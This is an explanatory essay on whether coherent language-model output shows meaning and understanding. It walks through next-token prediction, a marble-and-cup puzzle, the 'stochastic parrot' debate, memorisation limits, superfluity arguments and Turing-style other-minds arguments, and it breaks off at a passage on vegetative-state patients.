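# Is a language model a mere pattern-completer? Coherent behaviour as evidence of meaning and understanding

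## What a language model does and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Their replies are mostly coherent, meaning that the parts of a reply are consistent with one another, with earlier replies, with what they imply and with the facts. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what this coherence shows. Some think it is good evidence that the model understands its subject, while others think it continues patterns of words and understands nothing.

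In the seventeenth century, Descartes thought no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, though "the dullest of men" can (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). As of late 2026, the leading models converse on almost any subject, write and repair large programs, and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They also search the web, run code and act on the results over many steps without a person guiding each one, when they run inside a program that passes their output to other software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness.

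### How the text comes out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, each with its own number. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The pieces need not match grammatical units.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer using the surrounding text. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. At the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability that each token on its list comes next, given everything before it. This probability is written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …,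 tokenᵢ₋₁), and computing it is called next-token prediction.

Suppose the text so far is a puzzle and the start of its answer: "A marble lies on a table under an upturned cup. Someone lifts the cup and puts it in a microwave. Where is the marble? The marble is". The probabilities below are invented, but real models produce numbers of this kind.

| The text so far ends in | Probabilities for the next token |
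|---|---|
| "The marble is" | "on" 0.62, "in" 0.21, "still" 0.09, all others 0.08 |
| "The marble is on" | "the" 0.95, all others 0.05 |
| "The marble is on the" | "table" 0.80, "floor" 0.06, all others 0.14 |
| "The marble is in" | "the" 0.96, all others 0.04 |
| "The marble is in the" | "microwave" 0.70, "cup" 0.25, all others 0.05 |

The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Early choices therefore affect later ones. After "in", for example, "table" has almost no chance of being picked. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives "on the table" a probability of 0.62 × 0.95 × 0.80, about 0.47, and "in the microwave" 0.21 × 0.96 × 0.70, about 0.14.

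The answer a user sees depends on how the program picks each token. If it always takes the most probable token, this model answers "on the table" every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model answers "in the microwave" about one time in seven. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of it. A single good or bad answer is weak evidence about a model, whichever side of the dispute cites it. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) put 100 easy commonsense questions to eight models, ten times each. On average, the share of questions a model answered correctly on all ten runs was about ten percentage points lower than its overall accuracy.

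### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine how each layer transforms the vectors. Developers set the weights in two stages.

In pretraining, developers run the model over text from web pages, books, articles and code, often trillions of words in total. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.62 gives a penalty of about 0.48, and a probability of 0.21 gives about 1.56. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the marble puzzle without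 the start of an answer, it might well write a second puzzle, since puzzles often come in lists.

Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They also collect human ratings of its outputs and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more probable. They further train recent "reasoning" models to write out long working before the final answer. The model takes this working as input, like any other text, and Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve step-by-step problems that they cannot solve in a single pass through their layers.

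Post-training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the picture of it as a filter for politeness over an unchanged text-predictor. The finished assistant still outputs a probability for each next token, so "next-token predictor" remains a correct description of the mechanism. But the probabilities are no longer estimates of how a web page would continue, because they now also reflect which answers the raters preferred and the training rewarded.

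Both parties to the dispute can accept the description so far, which covers what goes into the model, what comes out and how developers adjust the weights. It does not explain what kind of processing in those billions of weights makes "table" more probable than "microwave".

### Four questions about one reply

Suppose the model replies, "The marble is on the table." This reply raises four questions, which people often confuse with one another when they argue about language models.

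We can ask whether the sentence means anything, and also whether the model means anything by it. The first question is about sentence meaning, which is the meaning a sentence has in its language, whoever or whatever produced it. The second is about speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey by producing the sentence. A recorded announcement at a railway station can have sentence meaning without speaker meaning, since "The 9.15 is late" means something in English but the loudspeaker doesn't intend to convey anything.

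Understanding is at least a grasp of how the parts of a subject or a sentence fit together, good enough to handle new cases. What else it requires is in dispute. Understanding and speaker meaning can each occur without the other, at least for a particular stretch of language. A singer who has learned an Italian aria by sound may mean to move the audience without understanding a word of it, while someone who silently follows a lecture understands it without meaning anything by any words.

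A model is conscious if being that model feels like something. Consciousness doesn't require understanding language, since a newborn presumably feels pain but understands no sentences. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. The dispute about coherent behaviour concerns sentence meaning, speaker meaning and understanding, and we can address much of it without settling whether models have experiences.

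Some theories link these questions, for instance by holding that a name refers to a thing only if the speaker intends it to. That claim needs an argument. Without one, showing that a model isn't conscious does not show that it lacks understanding, and showing that its sentences have meaning does not show that anyone means them. Lin gives a mixed answer, holding that current models have substantial "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

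### The two cases in brief

Sceptics hold that the model has only processed text, so its reply reflects how people write about marbles and cups rather than any grasp of those objects. The best-known phrase for this view is "stochastic parrot". Sceptics point to failures that would seem bizarre in anything that understood the question. One of Tang's examples asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The eight models averaged 40% on questions of that type.

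Defenders reply that models answer questions nobody has written before, draw out consequences and correct their own mistakes. People, they say, credit one another with understanding on similar grounds. They add that a simple training goal does not imply simple processing, since predicting text well may require much knowledge of what the text describes. Critics answer that defenders are here crediting the model with inner workings that nobody has verified.

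Both arguments have weaknesses. Tang's test had only five questions of the rental-car type and no formal comparison with people. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% over all 100 questions, while the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and stronger models have appeared since. If models keep failing less often, the argument based on their failures will weaken. The defenders' comparison with people assumes that the same behaviour should be interpreted the same way in a system with a very different history, which sceptics deny.

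### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

"Coherent behaviour shows that the model understands" can express two quite different claims.

The evidential claim is that coherent behaviour is a sign of understanding, as a high temperature is a sign of infection. The sign can be strong, but it is distinct from the infection and can have another cause, such as a recent sauna. The constitutive claim is that understanding consists in coherent behaviour of the right range and flexibility. Similarly, someone who reliably swims in all sorts of water can swim, and their swimming is not a sign of some further hidden fact.

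The two claims lead to different conclusions about the same discovery. Suppose a model answers the marble puzzle and a thousand variants correctly, and engineers then find that it retrieved every answer from a stored list. On the evidential claim, this is like learning about the sauna, because the good answers had a source other than understanding. On the constitutive claim, the list matters only if there are further questions the system would get wrong. Research into the inner workings of models can therefore directly overturn the conclusion that a model understands on the evidential claim, but on the constitutive claim it can do so only through the predictions it supports about behaviour.

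Keller and Eisenmann report a similar division, from a 2026 framework by Huili Chen and colleagues, between ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it shows satisfactory patterns of behaviour. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of the subject. A system could meet only the ability-based standard, so two people who agreed on every fact about it could still disagree about whether it understands.

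Even someone who accepts the constitutive claim can treat test results only as evidence, because the claim concerns everything the system would do across an open-ended range of cases, and testers see only some of them. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying ability. Millière and Buckner call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence. A model can succeed because the question was in its training text, and it can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as an awkward question format.

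Arguments about everyday practice also tend to skip a step. If coherent use of language is the only test of understanding people apply to one another, then it is the best evidence of understanding they have. The claim that understanding is nothing more than such use needs a further argument.

### The marble and the microwave

The marble puzzle is useful because it is short and its answer is beyond dispute. The marble is on the table, because the cup was upside down and nothing held the marble from below when the cup was lifted. The reader is told where the marble started, that the cup was upside down, and where the cup went, but has to infer that the marble did not go with it.

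A similar puzzle was among OpenAI's demonstrations when it announced its o1-preview model in September 2024. Someone puts a strawberry in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, and then puts the cup in a microwave, and the model has to work out where the strawberry is. One contributor to *OpenAI o1 experiments*, a thread on the forum of the browser maker Vivaldi, tried the question on a dozen free chatbots and settings, and four got it right. The wrong answers, in nearly identical wording, described the strawberry as resting on the inside surface of a cup that faced downwards. Futurism's *Counting Letters* quotes a user who found that even o1-preview was wrong 75% of the time.

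That history makes a correct answer in 2026 harder to interpret. The strawberry puzzle and its solution have been on the web for two years, and a model may have met them in training. So the first answer should count for less than the answers to further questions, especially ones that change the situation:

- **The card.** Before lifting the cup, someone slides a stiff card under its rim, then carries cup and card together to the microwave. Where is the marble now? (In the microwave.)
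- **The heat.** In the original story, someone runs the microwave for a minute and then picks up the marble. Is it hot? (No, it never left the table.)
- **The exceptions.** What else could have made the marble travel with the cup? (Glue inside the cup would do, or a cup that stood upright with the marble in it.)

A system that has merely associated "on the table" with stories about upturned cups would fail the card question. The heat question tests whether the first answer affects later ones. The question about exceptions has no single stock reply, and answering it requires some grasp of why the marble stayed behind. A tester could also ask the model to explain itself, but the explanation would just be more behaviour. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that the steps reasoning models write out can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct.

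Part of the skill is keeping track of where things are, which is no longer especially hard for models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used short stories ranging from one object in one place to four objects moving among four places. According to its title, the ability appears in models with fewer than a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and exceeds that of people. The marble example also requires some physics, and people make mistakes with this sort of physics too.

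Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday scenes that differed by a word or so. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models alike judge that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, both often fail to choose "colder". People averaged 71% over the whole test, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Inattention does not seem to explain the human errors, since a second group of participants tended to repeat theirs when they saw the same question again, and even justified them. If one wrong answer after a small change of wording proved a lack of understanding, many of these people would lack it too. A wrong answer to the card question is some evidence that a model lacks understanding, but how much depends on how the model answers further variants.

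## What it means to call a model a mere pattern-completer

Both sides accept that a language model continues patterns of text. They disagree about the word "mere", which adds the claim that regularities among words explain everything the model produces, with no understanding involved. People often mean quite different things by this claim, some of them false and others still unresolved.

### The stochastic parrot

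The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about the costs and social harms of ever larger models. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". The last phrase is the important part of the definition. "Stochastic" means random, but randomness matters less here, because a program that always picks the most probable token makes no random choices, and nobody thinks it understands more for that reason.

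Bender and colleagues give two reasons for that phrase. First, languages pair forms with meanings, and the training text contains only the forms. Second, people who talk to each other want to convey something and keep track of what the other person thinks, whereas the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They conclude that a language model writes without communicative intent and without any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", because readers habitually imagine an author with beliefs and intentions and interpret the words accordingly.

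That is plausible for tone, tact and hints, where a reader may well find sympathy that nobody intended. It is much less plausible for whether a reply contradicts an earlier one or whether a program runs, because these kinds of coherence don't depend on what the reader imagines.

Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage sentence by sentence and mostly sympathises with it. Salvaggio raises the obvious rebuttal that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but answers that the data preserve the form of such exchanges and not the intent behind them: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". Salvaggio still finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, since companies use human ratings to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. The 2021 argument has a further gap, because the lack of a listener in training is a reason to doubt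 that the model intends anything, but not that a system could work out from text how cups and tables behave.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", discussed the metaphor again in a March 2026 post, *No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot*. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and its commenters quote several passages from the post. Mitchell explains that "parroting" describes how a model learns, by following text piece by piece and getting a reward for predicting the next piece. Models produce short spans that are probable continuations of the preceding text, and "are not designed for verbatim playback of text". Mitchell also wants the phrase to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

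Mitchell distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that contain them, and does not count the larger systems as stochastic parrots. The title of Mitchell's post reflects this distinction. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related complaint that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies such as chess programs, protein prediction and language models. Both points are fair, but neither settles whether the language model inside a chatbot understands anything.

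*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* identifies at least seven claims that people make when they call a model a stochastic parrot, and objects that critics who lose the argument on one can move to another without admitting it. Some of these claims have little to do with mechanism. One is that a model cannot take part in reasoning because nobody can hold it to account for what it says, and no engineering result would refute that. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, also use the metaphor to ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", rather than whether models work.

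Someone who calls a model a "mere pattern-completer" may mean that it retrieves stored text, uses only counts of short word sequences, interpolates between familiar cases, or does nothing beyond its training objective. These four readings concern how the model produces its output, so evidence can bear on them.

### Retrieving stored text

On the retrieval reading, the model's replies are passages from its training text. If this is a claim about all replies, a single correct reply that appears nowhere in that text refutes it, and such replies are common. A proof of a previously unproved conjecture is a striking example. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce novel outputs, and they contrast language models with "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every reply in a giant table.

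The retrieval reading is true of some replies, though. Models reproduce some training passages word for word, and Bender and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted people's personal information from a model. Larger models were more vulnerable to this.

In 2021, nobody could rule out from size alone that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had stored all its training text. It had 175 billion weights, and Bender and colleagues list its training text at 570 gigabytes, or about 3.3 bytes per weight. Developers commonly use two bytes for each weight, and good compression shrinks English text to well under half its size, so the compressed text could have fit in the weights.

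Training texts have since grown enormously. To store a training text of 10 trillion words, or about 60 trillion bytes, a model with 100 billion weights would have to hold 600 bytes in each weight. Compressing the text to an eighth of its size would reduce this to 75 bytes, but each weight has room for only two. A model with ten times as many weights would still fall short by a factor of almost four. These capacities are upper limits, since they assume that the weights do nothing except store text. Millière and Buckner also cite a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues, which found that trained models have a bounded capacity for memorisation.

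A defender of the retrieval reading can argue instead that the model stitches new replies together from stored fragments. If the fragments are small enough, this claim can't be refuted, but it also explains little, because everything in this paragraph consists of fragments that have occurred before. The defender still has to explain how the model selects the right fragment for the occasion.

### Counting short word sequences

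In the oldest account, a model completes patterns by counting. An n-gram model records how often each word follows each short sequence of words in a large body of text. To continue a text, it looks up the last few words and favours whatever followed them most often. Bender and colleagues describe one for English that contained 1.8 trillion sequences.

Such a model runs out of data quickly. A list of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁴ four-token contexts, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. A training text of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them, about one in 600,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since most of the possible contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. The marble puzzle is a better test because it uses only ordinary English.

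Suppose a model has begun its answer with "The marble is". If each word or punctuation mark is one token and the question ends with a question mark, the last four tokens are "? The marble is". These tokens are the same in the original puzzle and in the version where someone slides a card under the cup, so a model that uses only them must compute the same probabilities in both cases. If it favours "on the table" for one puzzle, it also does so for the other, and one of the two answers is wrong. A model that reliably tells the puzzles apart must therefore use more than the last four tokens.

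The counting reading still fails with longer sequences. The original puzzle, up to and including "The marble is", is about 30 tokens long, and there are roughly 10¹⁴¹ possible sequences of that length. Almost every 30-token text that a user types will be new, so there will be no count to look up. An n-gram model usually handles this by falling back on a shorter sequence, which again leaves out the card.

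The 2021 parrot paper probably never meant this. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* takes the paper's definition to describe a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state, and declares that version refuted. A commenter objects that Bender and colleagues plainly knew the difference. That seems right, because they contrast n-gram models, which usually look at five words or fewer, with newer models that take in much longer stretches. The essay also goes too far in saying that language models are not Markovian. If a model computes its probabilities from a text of limited length, it is a Markov chain in the mathematician's sense, with the whole text as its state. Calling it a Markov chain doesn't specify how it gets from the text to the probabilities. The arithmetic refutes a table of counts, which is only one kind of Markov chain.

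### Interpolating between familiar cases

A model given a new text must therefore treat it as similar in some way to texts from its training. This suggests a more careful sceptical position, which Millière and Buckner describe in terms from statistics. On this view, models mostly succeed by interpolating, which means making predictions for cases sufficiently similar to training examples. They fail when they have to extrapolate, which means making predictions where the training data offer little or no support.

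Reliable success on cases far from anything in the training data would refute the interpolation reading. Behavioural tests can look for such success only after someone decides what counts as far. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that changing the names in a familiar puzzle hardly makes it a new task. They also say that it is unclear how much novelty a fair test requires, and that the sceptic ought to settle this. They add that people's performance on cognitive tests also depends heavily on what they have seen before and how the tester words the task.

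The marble puzzle illustrates the difficulty. The card version is worded much like the original, so a system that borrowed its answer from the closest wording would say "on the table". But the card holds the marble up much as a tray would, and a system that interpolated between stories about carrying marbles on trays would get the right answer. A system that groups stories by what supports what, however they are worded, already has a good part of what we would want from understanding. So "it only interpolates" counts against understanding when the similarity is superficial, but not obviously otherwise. A sceptic who calls every success interpolation after the fact, whatever the similarity turns out to be, is no longer making a claim that evidence could refute.

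### Doing nothing beyond the training objective

The broadest reading, and the most common in conversation, is that a language model only predicts the next token because that is what it was built to do. As a description of the output, this is true of every language model, and no experiment could refute it. But it does not follow that the model's abilities are limited in any particular way.

Millière and Buckner call the inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that it ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake would remain even if post-training did not exist. Natural selection shaped the heart because animals with better hearts left more offspring, but that fact doesn't explain what a heart does.

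Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. Next-token prediction on varied text covers a great many tasks like these, and it is hard to see how such a general description could exclude the abilities that some of them require.

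A more formal argument comes from Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. Suppose a tiny language contains just two sentences, "the cup fell" and "the cup broke". To check whether "the cup fell" belongs to it, take all the sentences that end in "fell" and strip that word off, which leaves "the cup". Strip off "cup", then "the", and the empty string remains. A sequence belongs to the language exactly when stripping its words in turn leaves the empty string among the remainders. In symbols, for a sequence w₁…wₙ and a language L,

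w₁…wₙ ∈ L if and only if ε ∈ ∂w₁ … ∂wₙ L,

where ε is the empty string and ∂w is the operation of keeping the sequences that end in w and removing that w. Each step gives a training example, with the removed word as the target and the remaining text as the input. Gomes and Shyam conclude that next-token prediction is a method for acquiring a language and implies nothing about how the model can use it afterwards.

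The formal part shows that the objective determines which continuation is rewarded, but not how the model finds it. It does not show that a model understands anything, since an n-gram model could learn from the same pairs of input and target. Gomes and Shyam also note that researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as the model and its training data grow, but not how well it will do on tests of reasoning. That gap would be strange if the objective fully described what the model does.

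Predictions about a model's abilities based on its training objective have been wrong before. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that a 2020 paper co-written by Bender said correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". Models without post-training now do this easily.

But training on text full of reasoning does not guarantee that a model learns to reason. Millière and Buckner note that some abilities look less surprising after a search of the training data. A model that suggests plausible chess moves may have seen thousands of recorded games. We cannot tell from the training objective alone whether a model has learned to reason in a given case or is drawing on similar examples in its training data.

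### If prediction explains the output, is understanding superfluous?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue from simplicity. On this argument, the sceptic need not show that the model lacks understanding, only that we have no reason to bring it in:

1. Next-token prediction, learned from a vast amount of human text, explains the model's coherent output.
2. If something other than understanding explains the output, then the output gives us no reason to posit understanding.
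3. So the model's coherent output gives us no reason to posit understanding.

Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments of this type superfluity arguments. They distinguish them from exclusion arguments, in which a system's history or make-up rules out the mental capacity. They class the 2021 parrot paper as an exclusion argument because it argues that a model's training cannot give rise to understanding. The everyday remark "it's just predicting the next word" is usually a superfluity argument.

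For such an argument to succeed, they say, the two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. The explanation without understanding must also be the better one.

Explaining a model's output by its statistics does not obviously compete with explaining it by what the model understands. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing signals in nerves and muscles, or by saying that the person was thirsty, and most people accept both. Likewise, "the weights gave 'table' the highest probability" and "the model kept track of where the marble was" could both be true, if keeping track of the marble is what the weights were doing. The sceptic then has to explain why the two kinds of explanation exclude each other in models but not in people, or accept that neuroscience makes human understanding superfluous too. Some philosophers do think that physical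 explanations leave mental states with no causal role, but that worry applies to minds in general and gives no special reason to doubt that models understand.

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the explanations do compete in one important case, when a model reports having experiences. Its training on countless human reports of experience plausibly explains the words completely, and so competes with the suggestion that the model really has experiences. They do not say exactly what sets this case apart, but one clear difference is that being able to add would certainly help a system predict the answers to sums it has never seen, while feeling pain would not obviously help it predict what people write about pain. Where an ability would improve a model's predictions, training for prediction is a reason to expect the ability, or at least some substitute for it.

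The condition that the deflationary explanation be better usually rests on simplicity, since it posits fewer things. But simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and "it predicts the next token" has a serious defect. It fits whatever the model says. Here is what three explanations of a correct first answer to the marble puzzle lead us to expect when we ask about the card:

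| Explanation of the first answer | Expected answer to the card question |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the next token | Any answer at all |
| The model associates upturned cups with "on the table" | "On the table" (wrong) |
| The model keeps track of what holds the marble up | "In the microwave" (right) |

Grzankowski and colleagues make the same comparison for tests of whether a model can work out what someone falsely believes. They consider the objection that the deflationary explanation does make a prediction, namely that small changes to a test will cause the model to fail. They reply that this prediction comes from the hypothesis of superficial pattern-matching, and that next-token prediction is equally compatible with a general ability to reason about beliefs.

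This reply works against the slogan, but a sceptic can offer a more specific explanation. "The model associates upturned cups with 'on the table'" competes with the idea that the model tracks the marble, and it makes a prediction that could turn out true. Sometimes an explanation of this kind is the better one. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle was altered so that the parent who died was the mother or the surgeon was explicitly male. An association with the familiar riddle explains those replies better than an understanding of the altered story does.

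It explains those replies, but may not explain everything else the same models do. People who know that Noah built the Ark still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. They have the relevant knowledge but don't use it on that occasion. So a superfluity argument can succeed for one kind of reply, but the sceptic has to argue separately for each other kind.

### Statistics without meaning

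A general deflationary explanation therefore needs more content than "it predicts the next token". Titus (2024) offers the most developed candidate in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* In what Titus calls the statistics-of-occurrence strategy, developers train a neural network on a large amount of unlabelled text so that it exploits information about which words and phrases occur together. The resulting behaviour is "meaning-semblant", in that it resembles what a person might produce. Titus places ChatGPT in the same class as much simpler systems such as Word2Vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector, and argues against the suggestion that such systems have semantic understanding or even an early form of it.

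A statistical explanation is attractive because it accounts for how text can be informative even if its producer understands nothing. People write "cup" when they have cups in mind, so the pattern of where the word appears carries information about cups. A system can reproduce that pattern, and readers who know what "cup" means can recover the information. Tree rings similarly carry information about past rainfall, although trees don't understand rainfall. On this explanation, meaning influences how people write the training text and how readers interpret the output, but it plays no part in how the system produces that output.

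Unlike the slogan, this claim does compete with understanding. If a model works entirely from which words tend to appear together, it makes no use of any grasp of what the words are about. The claim also predicts that models will tend to go wrong when familiar wording suggests an answer that doesn't fit the facts of the case, as they did with the altered riddle.

The description fits ChatGPT less well than Word2Vec, because post-training also uses ratings, which are more than unlabelled text. A deeper problem is that "statistical information about words" covers both shallow and deep regularities. For example, it is a statistical fact about text that "in the microwave" is the more likely continuation in stories where someone slides a card under the cup before carrying it off. To exploit that fact across thousands of differently worded stories, with trays, lids or sheets of paper in place of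 the card, a model would have to detect something the stories share, and they share very little except the physical situation.

The statistical explanation accounts quite well for reports of feelings and riddles answered by rote, but it is still a conjecture about other replies. To explain a correct answer to a new variant of the marble puzzle, the sceptic has to say which regularities the model used and show that they are regularities of wording, and calling the model statistical doesn't do either.

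## The argument that behaviour is the only test we apply to people

Defenders of language models can object that the sceptic is asking for too much. Nobody demands to know which regularities a colleague's brain used before agreeing that the colleague understands a puzzle. We listen to the answer, perhaps ask another question, and make up our minds. The resulting argument is often called the other-minds argument, after the old philosophical problem of how anyone can know that other people have minds:

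1. We ascribe understanding to other people only on the strength of their behaviour, chiefly their coherent use of words.
2. Some language models behave in the same way.
3. Like cases deserve like treatment.
4. So we should ascribe understanding to those models.

The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in premise 1. If we judge people's understanding by behaviour alone, then a model that behaves as they do is like them in every respect that counts, and premise 3 applies directly. But if we also judge by something else, a model could match people's behaviour and still differ from them in a respect that counts.

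### Turing's oral examination

The argument goes back to a dispute between Alan Turing and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same goes for another person. Rather than argue about this for ever, Turing wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks".

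Turing expected Jefferson to accept a conversational test rather than doubt that other people have minds. In the usual modern version of that test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version with only one respondent, the viva voce or oral examination, to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

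In Turing's example, an examiner questions a candidate whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The candidate then agrees that Dickens's Mr Pickwick is in a way a reminder of Christmas, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

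Each question in this exchange depends on the previous answer, so a memorised speech about the sonnet would be useless almost at once. The card and heat questions about the marble work the same way. Turing thought that if a machine kept up answers of this quality, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", such as a recording with a switch to turn it on.

But Turing offers Jefferson only two options, to doubt everyone's mind or to accept the test. Jefferson could instead have believed that other people think, and based that belief on much more than their conversation. Turing also appeals to a convention, but people can adopt a convention to avoid tedious arguments whether or not it is true. This may not have troubled Turing, who considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with a question about the game. But anyone who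 wants to draw a conclusion about understanding needs a more direct argument.

### The lifelong pen-pal

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, imagines a pen-pal with whom you have exchanged letters all your life. You would infer that he had a mind without ever needing to see him. If a machine could write such letters equally well, Harnad argues, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind "just because it was a machine". His test requires that no judge be able to tell the machine's letters from a person's over a lifetime, rather than during "a 5-minute party trick".

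Harnad adds that neither the pen-pal's appearance nor any facts about biology play a role in our judgement, but in practice that is doubtful. Until recently every personal letter came from a human being, so readers could assume that the writer had a body and a childhood, and had learned the word "cup" while handling cups. An inference can depend on an assumption that nobody thinks about. A shopper who judges by smell that a peach is ripe assumes that it is a peach, and the same smell from a scented candle would show nothing about ripeness. Similarly, learning that the pen-pal was a machine would remove part of the support for our judgement, and although the remaining support might be enough, that would need to be shown.

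Harnad also has his own objection to the pen-pal test, which is that it is arbitrary to test only letter-writing when people can do much more. A computer pen-pal of the kind he had in mind could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter, or even that you had enclosed one. He therefore prefers a Total Turing Test, which a machine passes only if it can also do everything people do with objects. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he arranges such tests in a hierarchy, from fragments of human ability to letter-writing, then robotic ability, then a match in internal workings.

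Many current chatbots accept pictures, so they could name the flower's colour from a photograph. They would still be far from passing the robotic test, which would include picking the flower and finding a vase without knocking it over.

### What else we go on with people

We usually meet other people in person, which, as Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge, gives us much more to go on than we have with a chatbot or a hidden pen-pal. Other people have bodies like ours and act as we do, so we can reason from our own case. I know that when I say the marble is on the table, I have some grasp of where it is. You learned those words much as I did, you have a similar brain, and you reach for the table when someone asks you for the marble. The best explanation is that you also have some grasp of where it is.

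Philosophers have long objected that this reasoning generalises from one person to billions. But it is better than most generalisations from a single example, because similar causes produced all these people. Someone who opens a watch and finds a spring inside has good reason to expect springs in other watches from the same factory, but much less reason to expect one in a watch of unknown make, even if it keeps good time too.

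Grzankowski and colleagues still think we can do without the extra evidence. Having skin or a circulatory system seems to them irrelevant in principle to having a mind. They propose that we ascribe mental states to anything that seems rational and motivated over an extended dialogue, unless we have a "defeater", a special reason to think the appearances mislead.

A thought experiment about aliens gives this argument some support. Closer To Truth's *AI Mimics and AI Children* describes visitors who might have seven limbs and three spinning sonar heads. They greet us in the local language, trade their technology for molybdenum, and negotiate for a refuelling station at the south pole. According to the essay, only a few philosophers would wonder whether these visitors really had thoughts, even though they share neither our biology nor our upbringing.

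So we can reasonably say that something understands even if it doesn't have a body and upbringing like ours. But besides talking, the aliens have crossed space, and they use our language to get things they wanted before they met us. It would be very hard to explain their visit without supposing that they understand something. A chatbot that talks as well as the aliens but does nothing else gives us less evidence that it understands.

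### When doctors look past behaviour

In some cases, doctors don't rely only on outward behaviour to judge whether a person is aware. After a severe brain injury, some patients lie with their eyes open but obey no instructions and show no other sign of awareness. Doctors have traditionally called this a vegetative state.

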